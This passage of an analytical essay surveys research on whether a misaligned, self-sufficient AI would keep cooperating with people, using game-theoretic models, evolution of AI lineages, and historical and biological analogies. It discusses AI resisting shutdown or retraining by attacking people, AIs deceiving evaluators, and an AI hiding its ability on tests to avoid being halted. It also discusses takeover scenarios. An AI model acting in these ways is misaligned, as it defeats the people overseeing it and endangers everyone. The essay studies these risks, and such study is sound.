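Lo and Zhao reach much the same condition for a case with no shocks and perfect detection, in which helping spreads if the penalty for not helping reduces a copy's growth more than helping does. When they allow for mistakes in detection, a penalty can also be too harsh. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge a tenth of copies. Genuine helpers grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's growth. Above that range,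 pretenders do better because evaluators sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake.

### Copies, successors and breeders

Lo and Zhao's insurance argument requires copies in the same lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of one model may well all make the same choice in the same situation. If they always do, selection favours either full help or none. With a 5 per cent chance of a shock, it then favours full help only up to an R of about 0.16, whereas it favours at least some help up to 0.53 when copies act independently.

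Selection may also be slow. In simulations that started with mostly helpful AI and then removed human controls, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its long-run mix. At 50 cycles per human generation, that is 12 to 45 generations. Lee's median estimate for AI self-sufficiency is only 50 years, so the behaviour developers build in could matter more than the long-run mix.

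AI could change faster than this if it improved itself. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show that populations adapt faster when systems pass on what they have learned, and faster still when they also create and test variants of themselves, if they learn well enough. If the tests measure the wrong thing, more testing makes them adopt the wrong behaviour sooner.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their successors, while people decide which AIs get computing resources. A successor may have little in common with the system that designed it, so a helpful AI may not have helpful descendants. Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators brings extra resources, selection favours deception as well as ability. He suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement.

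Researchers disagree about whether developers' choices resemble natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could give the most influential AIs selfish tendencies. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is closer to domestication, in which breeders can choose docile animals. Developers also borrow ideas from rival lineages and redesign systems in large steps, whereas natural selection works best on small inherited differences. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They want people to keep complete, centralised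 control of AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

Today's developers are mostly breeders, since they decide which models to train and run. They have reason to favour models that customers will pay for, which resembles Lo and Zhao's rewards in normal cycles more than their insurance. After an ordinary outage, a data-centre operator would probably restore every customer's system, whether or not it had benefited anyone, which amounts to an accuracy of 50 per cent. Paying customers can also want things that harm other people. The insurance argument fits better at a later stage, when AI systems obtain their own computing power but still need people to repair it. Even then, it would work only if people had already learned to tell which systems deserved repair.

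## Whether contracts and law could make cooperation last

In Lo and Zhao's models, an AI benefits from helping people only if people reliably reward the AI systems that help. Contracts solve a similar problem between strangers, because a court can make whoever breaks a deal compensate the other side. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. They argue that these rights would make people safer, whether or not AIs deserve rights or can suffer.

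### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. If the AI resists, the police and the courts will side with the company. The AI can therefore expect to achieve almost nothing it wants unless it disables everyone who might help the company. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, but the whole population shares the risk that it will retaliate.

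Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between people and AI in which either side can attack the other. An attack by people can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
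| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So in this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

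Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it comes from assumptions that Salib and Goldstein state. The winner takes what the loser would have used, fighting destroys resources, and attacking is better than having to defend. They accept that other assumptions would produce a different game. For example, if a surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack an opponent it expected to hold back.

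Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A law against deleting AIs could keep the peace, but only while people exploit the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's example, under such a law, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying its owner and only 1,000 by fighting. People get 3,500 when it obeys, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If they did leave it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them.

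The promise is also fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999, the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000 to keep the peace, but there would be only 3,999 to divide. People would also be tempted to break the promise later, because whatever the AI gets from it comes out of their own share.

### Many small trades

Trade is different because it can leave both sides with more than they had. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without a contract, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the deal, but a side that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets 5. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the deal.

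The right to own property matters because otherwise the AI's owner could confiscate the AI's earnings. The right to sue over damage matters because otherwise people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. A court could handle a dispute as small as one over a single vaccine, but a contract in which both sides only promised not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

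A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but the two sides can trade again and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. If they expect to keep trading for longer than that, the payoffs become:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

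Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With these numbers, that is true only for a very patient AI. A gain of 3 in every round, forever, is worth 3/(1 − discount factor) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor per round is above 0.9994. A less patient AI would prefer to attack no matter how many rounds lay ahead. If a round lasts a day, the AI needs a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, which a fairly patient AI would have, but if a round lasts a year, almost nothing would be patient enough. So the result depends on how much the two sides gain from trade in a year compared with what an attack could seize, and the payoffs in the table are not estimates of either.

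Even when lasting trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Each has to be confident enough that the other will trade:

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, so the required confidence would be low. They also think passing the law could itself create confidence. If people granted these rights while AIs were still too weak to demand them, they would give up profits they could have kept, and later AIs could take that as evidence that people meant to cooperate.

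Evidence from human societies suggests that trade can reduce conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither finding concerns a partner that was about to stop needing the other.

### When both sides can see the end of trade

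The argument works only if trade has no known end. Suppose both sides know that trade will stop being worthwhile after 100 rounds, which will return them to the original game, where both attack and get 1,000. A side that attacks in round 100 while the other is still trading gets 5,000, while a side that waits gets 3 from that round's trade and then 1,000. Both therefore have a reason to attack in round 100, which gives them a reason to attack in round 99, and so on back to the present. This is worse for people than the original horizon objection, because the attack would come while they were still useful.

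An uncertain end is less dangerous if it is likely to be far off. Even an AI that did not discount the future would have to expect an average of about 1,667 more rounds for trade to be worth more to it than a successful surprise attack.

In a 2025 podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan asked Salib how worried people should be about this. Salib said he was "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides could predict a point in the near future when trade would lose its value, they would probably fight now, but said that an end two million years away would not matter. He pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources against little military resistance, but buys its coffee instead, because conquest would cost something and both countries expect to keep trading.

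Like Smith, Salib thinks comparative advantage could make cooperation last for a long time. In his example, an AI that values prime numbers above all else is short of chips, so it hires people to sweep around its servers while the chips keep searching for primes.

Filan objected that the wage might be too low to live on, and that an AI might find a job so hard to explain to a person that it would rather do the job itself. Salib accepted that both could happen and said that no economy guarantees any particular wage. He said his argument requires only that it "not be obvious" that people's comparative advantage will run out.

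Filan replied that in that case people had better not look into it, or at least not tell the AIs what they found. Salib still thought knowing was probably better, because people could use the years when trade was clearly worthwhile to influence what came after. For example, an AI might have to accept rules that slowed AI progress as a condition of keeping its rights. This answer is more promising than uncertainty alone, because a very capable AI would probably forecast the end of trade at least as well as people could.

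### AIs that need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human abilities with a wide margin on either side. People can control weaker systems without it. The most capable AIs, they write, "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. If the first AIs that people consider for legal rights are already that strong, Salib and Goldstein expect people to die whether or not they grant the rights.

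They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too fast for people to destroy those things first. It also couldn't be short of any resource that human work could help it save. Like Smith, they make an exception for an AI that is short of energy, though they suggest a powerful one might end the shortage by developing fusion power.

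The harder case is an AI that starts with moderate power and uses its rights to become stronger. It could trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on research and weapons, and attack once it had nothing left to fear or gain from people. People would lose that war, even if they might have won an earlier one. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights an early war is practically certain, so at worst the rights delay it. That follows from their first table, but if people could have kept such an AI under control without a war, granting it rights might create a new danger.

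They would therefore attach conditions. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to get better at tasks that people still do more efficiently. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. People could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. It would not have to be perfectly reliable to make an attack less attractive.

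Once an AI has property and contracts, it has something to lose, which makes fines possible. It is harder to say whether the AI would obey the law as it grew stronger. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the payoffs for attacking stay the same however long it and humans trade, but Filan suggested that an AI might use the chips people sold it to get better at war.

### Promises that a stronger party cannot make

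The political scientists James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), studied what happens when one side's power is growing. War is wasteful, so there is normally a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In an example from Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Fighting is then worth 40 per cent to each side, so both do better under any deal that gives each more than that. The commitment problem arises when such a deal exists but one side will have no reason to keep it later.

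Suppose people and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war in either year would destroy 20 of that year's units, and the winner would take the rest, plus everything in any later year. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but their chance will drop to 20 per cent next year because the AI will have improved.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × (80 + 100) = 144 units over the two years, and the AI can expect 0.2 × 180 = 36. A peaceful split of 150 for people and 50 for the AI would be better for both. But people can get at most 100 this year, so the AI would have to leave them 50 next year. By then the AI could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a war, so it would accept no less than that in peace, which would leave people at most 36. People attack now because the most they can count on from peace is 100 + 36 = 136, which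 is less than the 144 they can expect from fighting.

The AI would promise people 50 next year, and both sides would be better off if people could believe it. Nobody in this example is mistaken or wants a war for its own sake. The AI cannot offer a larger payment now instead, because people already get everything there is this year.

Peace would be possible if power shifted less. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, they would have to leave the AI just 40 units next year and could get up to 160 in total. With these numbers, peace is possible as long as people's later chance of winning is at least 30 per cent, though an AI that bargains hard might still offer them too little.

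### A shift in power between people and AI

Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe with AI because more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up AI development. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because the two sides have no time to adjust their agreement in small steps. He compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining a weapon that would change the balance of power. An AI that expected people to attack for this reason might attack first.

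Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power between people and the AI. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI as soon as people installed it, while winning the right to improve itself would make it stronger. A compromise would not solve this, since even a limited right to self-improvement would give the AI more power in the next round of bargaining.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, leaving 80 for the winner. If each side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 56 units from fighting, and no peaceful division of the 100 could give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because the odds of victory can't be worked out from tests of AI ability, and because people and AIs have never fought a war that either could learn from. He adds that people who see AIs only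 as tools may be overconfident.

If humans and AIs went to war, the usual limits on fighting might not apply. Armies often spare civilians partly so that the enemy will spare theirs, but an AI may have no civilians or cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides could recognise a border.

Goldstein also proposes limits on how fast AI improves, better measurement of its abilities and, as in his work with Salib, rights that encourage trade. Limiting the speed of improvement addresses the commitment problem most directly. Trade gives both sides more to lose from war, but it would have to be very valuable to outweigh a large shift in power. Goldstein, too, restricts his argument to AIs of roughly human power. He says bargaining models apply no better to a much stronger AI than to people stepping on anthills.

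### Stopping a change that both sides want

People might have a less drastic option than war, which is to halt the transition to more capable and independent AI and keep the agreement they already have. Mohseni models this choice over two periods and proves that people will halt the transition whenever they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off, even if some other agreement would have been better for both sides.

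Suppose people now get 30 per cent of resources and are 5 times as productive as before AI. Under his formulas, their welfare is about 0.78, and the AI, with a capability of 1, produces 0.7. If the transition goes ahead, the AI will be fully independent and ten times as capable, and people will be 20 times as productive.

| | Human welfare | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| People halt the transition | 0.78 | 0.7 |
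| It continues and people get 10% of resources | 0.86 | 9 |
| It continues and the AI cares only about its own goal | 0.32 | up to 10 |

Both sides do better in the middle row than if people halt the transition. But an independent AI that gives human welfare no weight has no reason to leave people 10 per cent. The last row assumes that a breakdown in bargaining costs people half their pre-AI welfare. People expect that outcome and stop the transition, so the AI produces 0.7 instead of 9.

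If the AI could commit in advance to sharing later, people would halt only when no such sharing could make both sides better off. Mohseni warns that any commitment device would have to bind an AI that may one day outthink those enforcing it. He recommends building such a device while people still have leverage, because its terms will depend on who is stronger when the two sides negotiate them.

An AI that cared enough about people would not need a contract. In the example, if the AI had all the bargaining power, its alignment would have to be about 0.7 for people to let the transition continue. This figure assumes that people's present welfare is fixed. In practice, a moderately aligned AI might already be giving people better terms, so they would have more to lose and be more willing to halt the transition.

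Many people would see a halt of this kind as a success, since they would give up some possible gains but avoid both a war and the worst outcome. But they have to know when to stop, and Mohseni shows why they might not. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to it and that evaluators catch 60 per cent of attempts to hide ability. It will then hide its ability if the disadvantage of doing so is less than 40 on the same scale. An aligned AI that wanted to continue would do the same, so catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was misaligned. Better measurement, as Goldstein recommends, could catch more of these attempts, but a rule that halted AIs purely for being capable would still give them a reason to defeat the measurement.

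### Law that AIs also rely on

A shared legal system might protect people without any special promise to them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care less about what robots want than about whether both sides accept the same law for settling disputes. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, their exact goals should not matter much. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that people have already used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others who look, talk and act differently.

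In a post quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared a world of far more capable robots to a country in which to retire. The comparison does not assume that people will stay useful, since retired people have few skills to sell and mostly want the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots applied the same law to people that they used to keep the peace among themselves. Even a modest "retirement income" would buy a lot in a very rich economy.

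The law would protect humans because the AIs need it for their own dealings. Suppose human property is worth 100 to a group of AIs and their own property is worth 100,000. If confiscating the human property raised the risk of their legal system collapsing by 1 percentage point, and a collapse would cost them everything, their expected loss would be 1,000, so they would do better to leave people alone. If the risk rose by only 0.05 of a point, the expected loss would be 50 and they would take the property.

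*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes initially doubting Hanson's claim because it seemed that a powerful AI would take someone's property whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the owner might produce with it. That doubt later weakened "somewhat". Hanson's argument adds damage to the legal system to the cost of stealing, and this cost could remain after people had nothing left to sell.

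Its size depends on whether AIs could make an exception for people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare human property to hens' eggs, think AIs could. Making an exception might be riskier if AIs differed greatly in power, because the weaker ones could reasonably fear they would be next. Making one would be safer if all the AIs could agree on a clear line between AIs and people.

Mohseni's objection to Hanson and to Salib and Goldstein is that contract rights keep the peace only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and its gains from trade with people vanish as it stops depending on them. If the law still binds the AI once people have no leverage, he argues, either another AI enforces it, and people depend on how much that AI cares about them, or the AI has a built-in constraint, which is a form of alignment.

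This seems right about a single dominant AI, which would have no equals to worry about. It is less convincing about a large population of AIs, because some might enforce property law for everyone to protect themselves, even if they didn't care about people. They would do so only as long as they believed that abandoning people's rights would put their own at risk.

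## What history and biology show about useful but weaker partners

Since the 1990s, no court or government has been able to stop armed groups from taking what they want in much of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some groups loot villages and leave, while others settle, collect taxes and keep rivals out, much as Olson's theory of bandits predicts. Economists have used the region to test what makes a group settle and what happens to villagers when the group can no longer tax them.

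### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied how Congolese armed groups responded to sudden changes in mineral prices. His team worked with villagers to reconstruct what had happened each year since 1995 in 239 villages and 411 mining sites. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and buyers pushed the mineral's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors sought a safe asset. The armed groups had caused neither change, so their behaviour afterwards was probably a response to the prices.

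Coltan is bulky, and carriers bring it out on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the path and tax every load. When the coltan price rose, groups took control of mines, set up customs posts and provided security, mainly near airstrips from which traders could fly the coltan out. A gold miner finds 0.1 to 10 grams a day, which is easy to hide. When the gold price rose, groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, taxed food markets there and charged miners for permission to work. The effects were moderate. A doubling of the coltan price raised a combined measure of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and a doubling of the gold price raised the village measure by 0.33.

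Competition to become the ruler was violent. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points.

Whether villagers gained from having a ruler depended on who the ruler was. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias than with no ruler, and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, which were also taxing people illegally. Households under armed groups that represented outside interests were no better off than those with no ruler, although one version of the estimate suggests some benefit. These groups provided security at mines about as often as the militias did. An AI that gave human welfare no weight would be more like these groups than like a militia that villagers had formed to protect themselves.

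*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened when an outside group lost its tax base. The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, governed most of Basile, a remote chiefdom. It ran courts and collected about $65 a year from each household, probably 7 to 11 per cent of income. Villages under its rule were attacked half as often as other villages. In 2009, some 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove the FDLR out, but the army was too weak to protect the villages afterwards, and the fighters settled in a nearby forest.

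The FDLR then began robbing the people it had governed. The yearly chance that it would attack one of these villages rose by 24 percentage points, from 7 per cent before the operation, and stayed higher for four or five years. Attacks by other armed groups did not increase. Villagers described about nine-tenths of the additional attacks as pillage. The fighters avoided villages where the army was present and chose richer households, which is hard to explain as war or revenge. In an interview for an earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), a fighter said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". An average raid took goods worth about $20 per household, less than a third of the yearly tax, but the yearly chance of a kidnapping in a village rose by 24 points and that of a rape by 18.

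This is unusually direct evidence that a ruler with a shorter horizon does more damage. The study compares the same fighters and villages before and after the operation, and the FDLR is unlikely to have suddenly stopped caring about the villagers, since it already had few ties to them. But the FDLR still needed what the villagers produced after it could no longer tax them. A self-sufficient AI would not need their food and cattle, though it might want their land. The FDLR is more like an AI that people had partly dislodged, for instance by cutting off its income while leaving it able to steal.

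An earlier peace agreement that offered rebels positions in the army worked better at first, and violence did not rise in the villages it affected. But more armed groups formed over the following years. Henn and colleagues attribute this partly to the government being unable to promise that it would not bargain with future rebels too. People who made a deal with one AI to hold back could likewise be unable to promise that they would not bargain with later ones, which could encourage more AIs to make threats.

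### Treaties and battles in North America

European settlers bought furs, deerskins and often land from Native Americans. In 1994, Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain why this trade gave way to war. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, they found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, when fighting became the main way of settling disputes. Their model compares the costs of raiding and trading. In The American Conservative's account of the model, better weapons on one side make fighting more likely, and clear land rights that other tribes recognise make bargaining more likely.

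Who pays for the fighting also matters. In the early decades, settlers who wanted Native American land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The army that the federal government built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s let them pass the cost on to taxpayers, so they lobbied the government to seize land for them. Army officers also needed battles to win promotion. According to a summary of the evidence quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, after the government had ratified about 368 treaties, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*.

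Counting treaties makes the early period look more peaceful than it was, because the stronger side could use a treaty to take land. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes treaties as a practical choice when neither colonising power could defeat the tribes. After 1812 the population balance shifted, and officials got many signatures through fraud or duress. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the tribe's land in the Southeast, though most of the tribe opposed it, and thousands died when the army forced the tribe west.

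Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the U.S. government used its military strength to pay less for land. In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of almost 600 treaties and found that the terms became harsher as the relative power of the United States grew. This is close to what Mohseni's model predicts when one side gains bargaining power.

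Tribes were losing people to disease throughout this period, so relative power was changing for reasons unrelated to the army. Settlers mostly wanted land, which survives a battle, whereas an AI that wanted working chip factories would have more to lose from a war, at least until it could rebuild them.

### Workers who were needed and unfree

The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made cotton profitable across the American South and greatly increased the demand for enslaved workers. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. Planters had a strong financial incentive to keep enslaved people alive, since they were among the most valuable property in the country. That incentive did not stop owners and traders from moving about a million of them from older plantations to new cotton land, often separating families.

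Thompson suggests that a patient slave-owner would educate workers if this raised output. Several Southern states instead made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, largely because legislators feared revolts. An owner who depends on workers has to weigh what they could produce against what they might do with more knowledge and freedom, and an AI worried about people switching it off would face a similar choice. Slavery in the South ended because of a war, while planters still needed the labour.

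Milder coercion has also increased with demand for labor. Until 1875, British employers could have workers prosecuted, and even jailed, for leaving a job before their contract ended. *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, a 2013 paper by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, found that prosecutions rose when higher prices for textiles, iron and coal made workers in those industries more valuable. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where employers had prosecuted more workers.

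This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which more productive employers use more coercion. It also suggests that legal limits can greatly help workers whose usefulness has not protected them. An AI might spend less on coercion than planters or mill owners did, because it could watch workers constantly without hiring overseers.

### States that live on oil

Most governments need citizens who work and pay taxes. A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers and officials without their taxes, which is one proposed reason many oil-rich countries are badly governed. This is part of what political scientists call the "resource curse". *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

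Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also affect how their rulers behave. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested the reverse. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil had begun to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and started collecting most of the profits. If they are right, whether rulers can spend the oil money freely matters more than whether a country has oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one.

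The Congo study supports this more specific version. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups that had been running courts and tax offices in nearby villages dismantled them, because they could earn more by taxing loads at the mines. Sánchez de la Sierra calls this an administrative resource curse. Groups expanded their tax administrations when the price of gold rose. Profits from a few very large data centres would probably be more like coltan revenue, since a government could collect them without dealing with most of its citizens.

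The Gulf states are evidence against the view that people are treated well because their work is needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have fewer rights, while citizens receive generous benefits even though the state needs their labour much less. But the rulers of these countries have reasons to keep citizens content, such as family ties and fear of revolt, that an AI might not have.

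### Companies and governments that stop needing workers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource-curse argument to AI. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will get most of their income from it and will have less reason to invest in ordinary people. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace more senior people. This could happen even if AI had no goals of its own and all the managers and officials were human. They recommend preventing AI catastrophes with defensive technology, spreading AI tools that make people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions.

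*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that people influence the economy and the state both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and simply because neither can run without their work. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they earn money from it, and the customer can buy it mainly because the customer is paid for work too. About 60 per cent of US output goes to labour. If that income went to the owners of machines instead, the economy could keep producing, but much less of its output would be for the people who used to earn wages.

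According to the paper, several pressures are likely to speed this up. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to faster competitors. Employing a person involves payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to software. Young people who expect machines to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more attractive. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politicians, and a government that relies on taxes from AI has little reason to ensure that citizens are represented. It might also use AI to shape public opinion, making it harder for people to organise against these changes.

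Brutal governments have always relied on people, and according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, that reliance eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Full automation would remove that limit. This would weaken the argument that a misaligned AI would keep human society going, because human institutions might have made most people unnecessary before any AI had the power to decide.

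The incentives are plausible, but evidence from oil states suggests that the outcome also depends on who controls the income. Norway saves much of its oil revenue in a publicly owned fund. While employers and governments still need voters, they could demand a similar fund for AI profits. The argument from incentives is stronger for countries where citizens already have little say.

### Horses and tractors

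Machines replaced most working horses and mules in the United States within about two generations. The Department of Agriculture counted more than 26 million horses and mules on farms around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors were rare at the start of that period and numbered more than 4 million by the end. Trucks and cars replaced horses on the roads.

Around 1915, feed for horses and mules used about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. A farmer who bought a tractor could use that land to grow food for sale, so the animals' upkeep became a reason to get rid of them, as Smith's explanation implies. The decline was gradual partly because many farmers stopped breeding horses but kept using the ones they had. Mule numbers peaked about a decade after horse numbers. Many mules worked on Southern cotton farms, which were slower to mechanise.

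Americans still keep several million horses, mostly for riding and other recreation. These horses survive because people like them, and a completely misaligned AI would lack that kind of motive.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own land, vote and foresee their replacement, so they could use the years before it to protect themselves. But farmers didn't have to worry that horses would sabotage tractors or compete with them, so they could let the number of horses fall slowly. An AI that regarded people as a threat might act against them sooner.

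### Mitochondria and farm animals

Some of the longest partnerships in nature are between very unequal partners. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the usable energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, and Mohseni points out that this put the host in control of them. Mitochondria have lasted as parts of the cell, but it would be odd to call them free, since human mitochondria keep only 37 genes and cannot live on their own.

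Even the partnership between cells and their mitochondria can end. In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016), Anna Karnkowska and colleagues sequenced the genome of Monocercomonoides, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, and found no trace of mitochondria. The gut has little oxygen, and the microbe gets its energy from reactions that don't need mitochondria. Mitochondria usually have another essential job, helping to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. The microbe's ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that could do this job instead, which allowed them to lose mitochondria altogether.

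This closely resembles the horizon objection, since the host lost its partner only after replacing everything the partner did. But Monocercomonoides was the first such case biologists had found. Many other microbes that live without oxygen have kept shrunken mitochondria for the remaining tasks. Substitutes also evolve without planning, so a useful one may take a very long time to appear, whereas an AI could set out to build one.

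Soybeans appear to cut support to a partner that stops contributing, even when they have not replaced it. Bacteria in nodules on their roots convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some nodules with a gas mixture containing almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria could no longer supply any. In their 2003 report, *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, these bacteria reproduced only about half as much as those in normal air, apparently because the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. Mohseni cites this work to argue that sanctions require leverage, meaning that each side has to be able to withhold something the other needs, although in this case the plant has most of the leverage.

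In domestication, one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Measured by numbers, it has been very successful. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one. The stronger partner can also change the weaker one's body greatly and quickly. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds.

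Chickens reproduce within months, whereas a human generation takes about 25 years. An AI would therefore need a long time to breed people to suit its needs, and doing so would probably be pointless if it expected robots to replace them sooner. Domestication is a better guide to what might happen if an AI depended on people for centuries than if it needed them only briefly.

### How much an analogy can prove

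Thompson opens with Viking raiders and with feudal lords who extracted tribute from serfs, and later argues for restraint from the example of African villagers who traded with armed caravans. A pessimist could cite only the first two examples. Mitochondria can also support either side, depending on whether the writer mentions Monocercomonoides, a single-celled organism whose ancestors had mitochondria and lost them.

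Nobody has a complete list of cases in which a stronger party stopped needing a weaker one, so nobody can say how often those cases ended badly. The known cases are also a biased sample. Biologists can still study partnerships that lasted, but many that failed left no trace. In human history the bias may run the other way, because chroniclers wrote more about conquests than about neighbours who kept trading.

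Analogies are more useful for checking a particular step in an argument. The Congo studies and the research on British labour law compare places or periods in which one thing changed. They give some reason to believe that shorter time horizons increase looting and that greater demand for workers can increase coercion. They cannot show how likely either effect would be with AI, but they are evidence against the idea that being useful is enough to secure good treatment.

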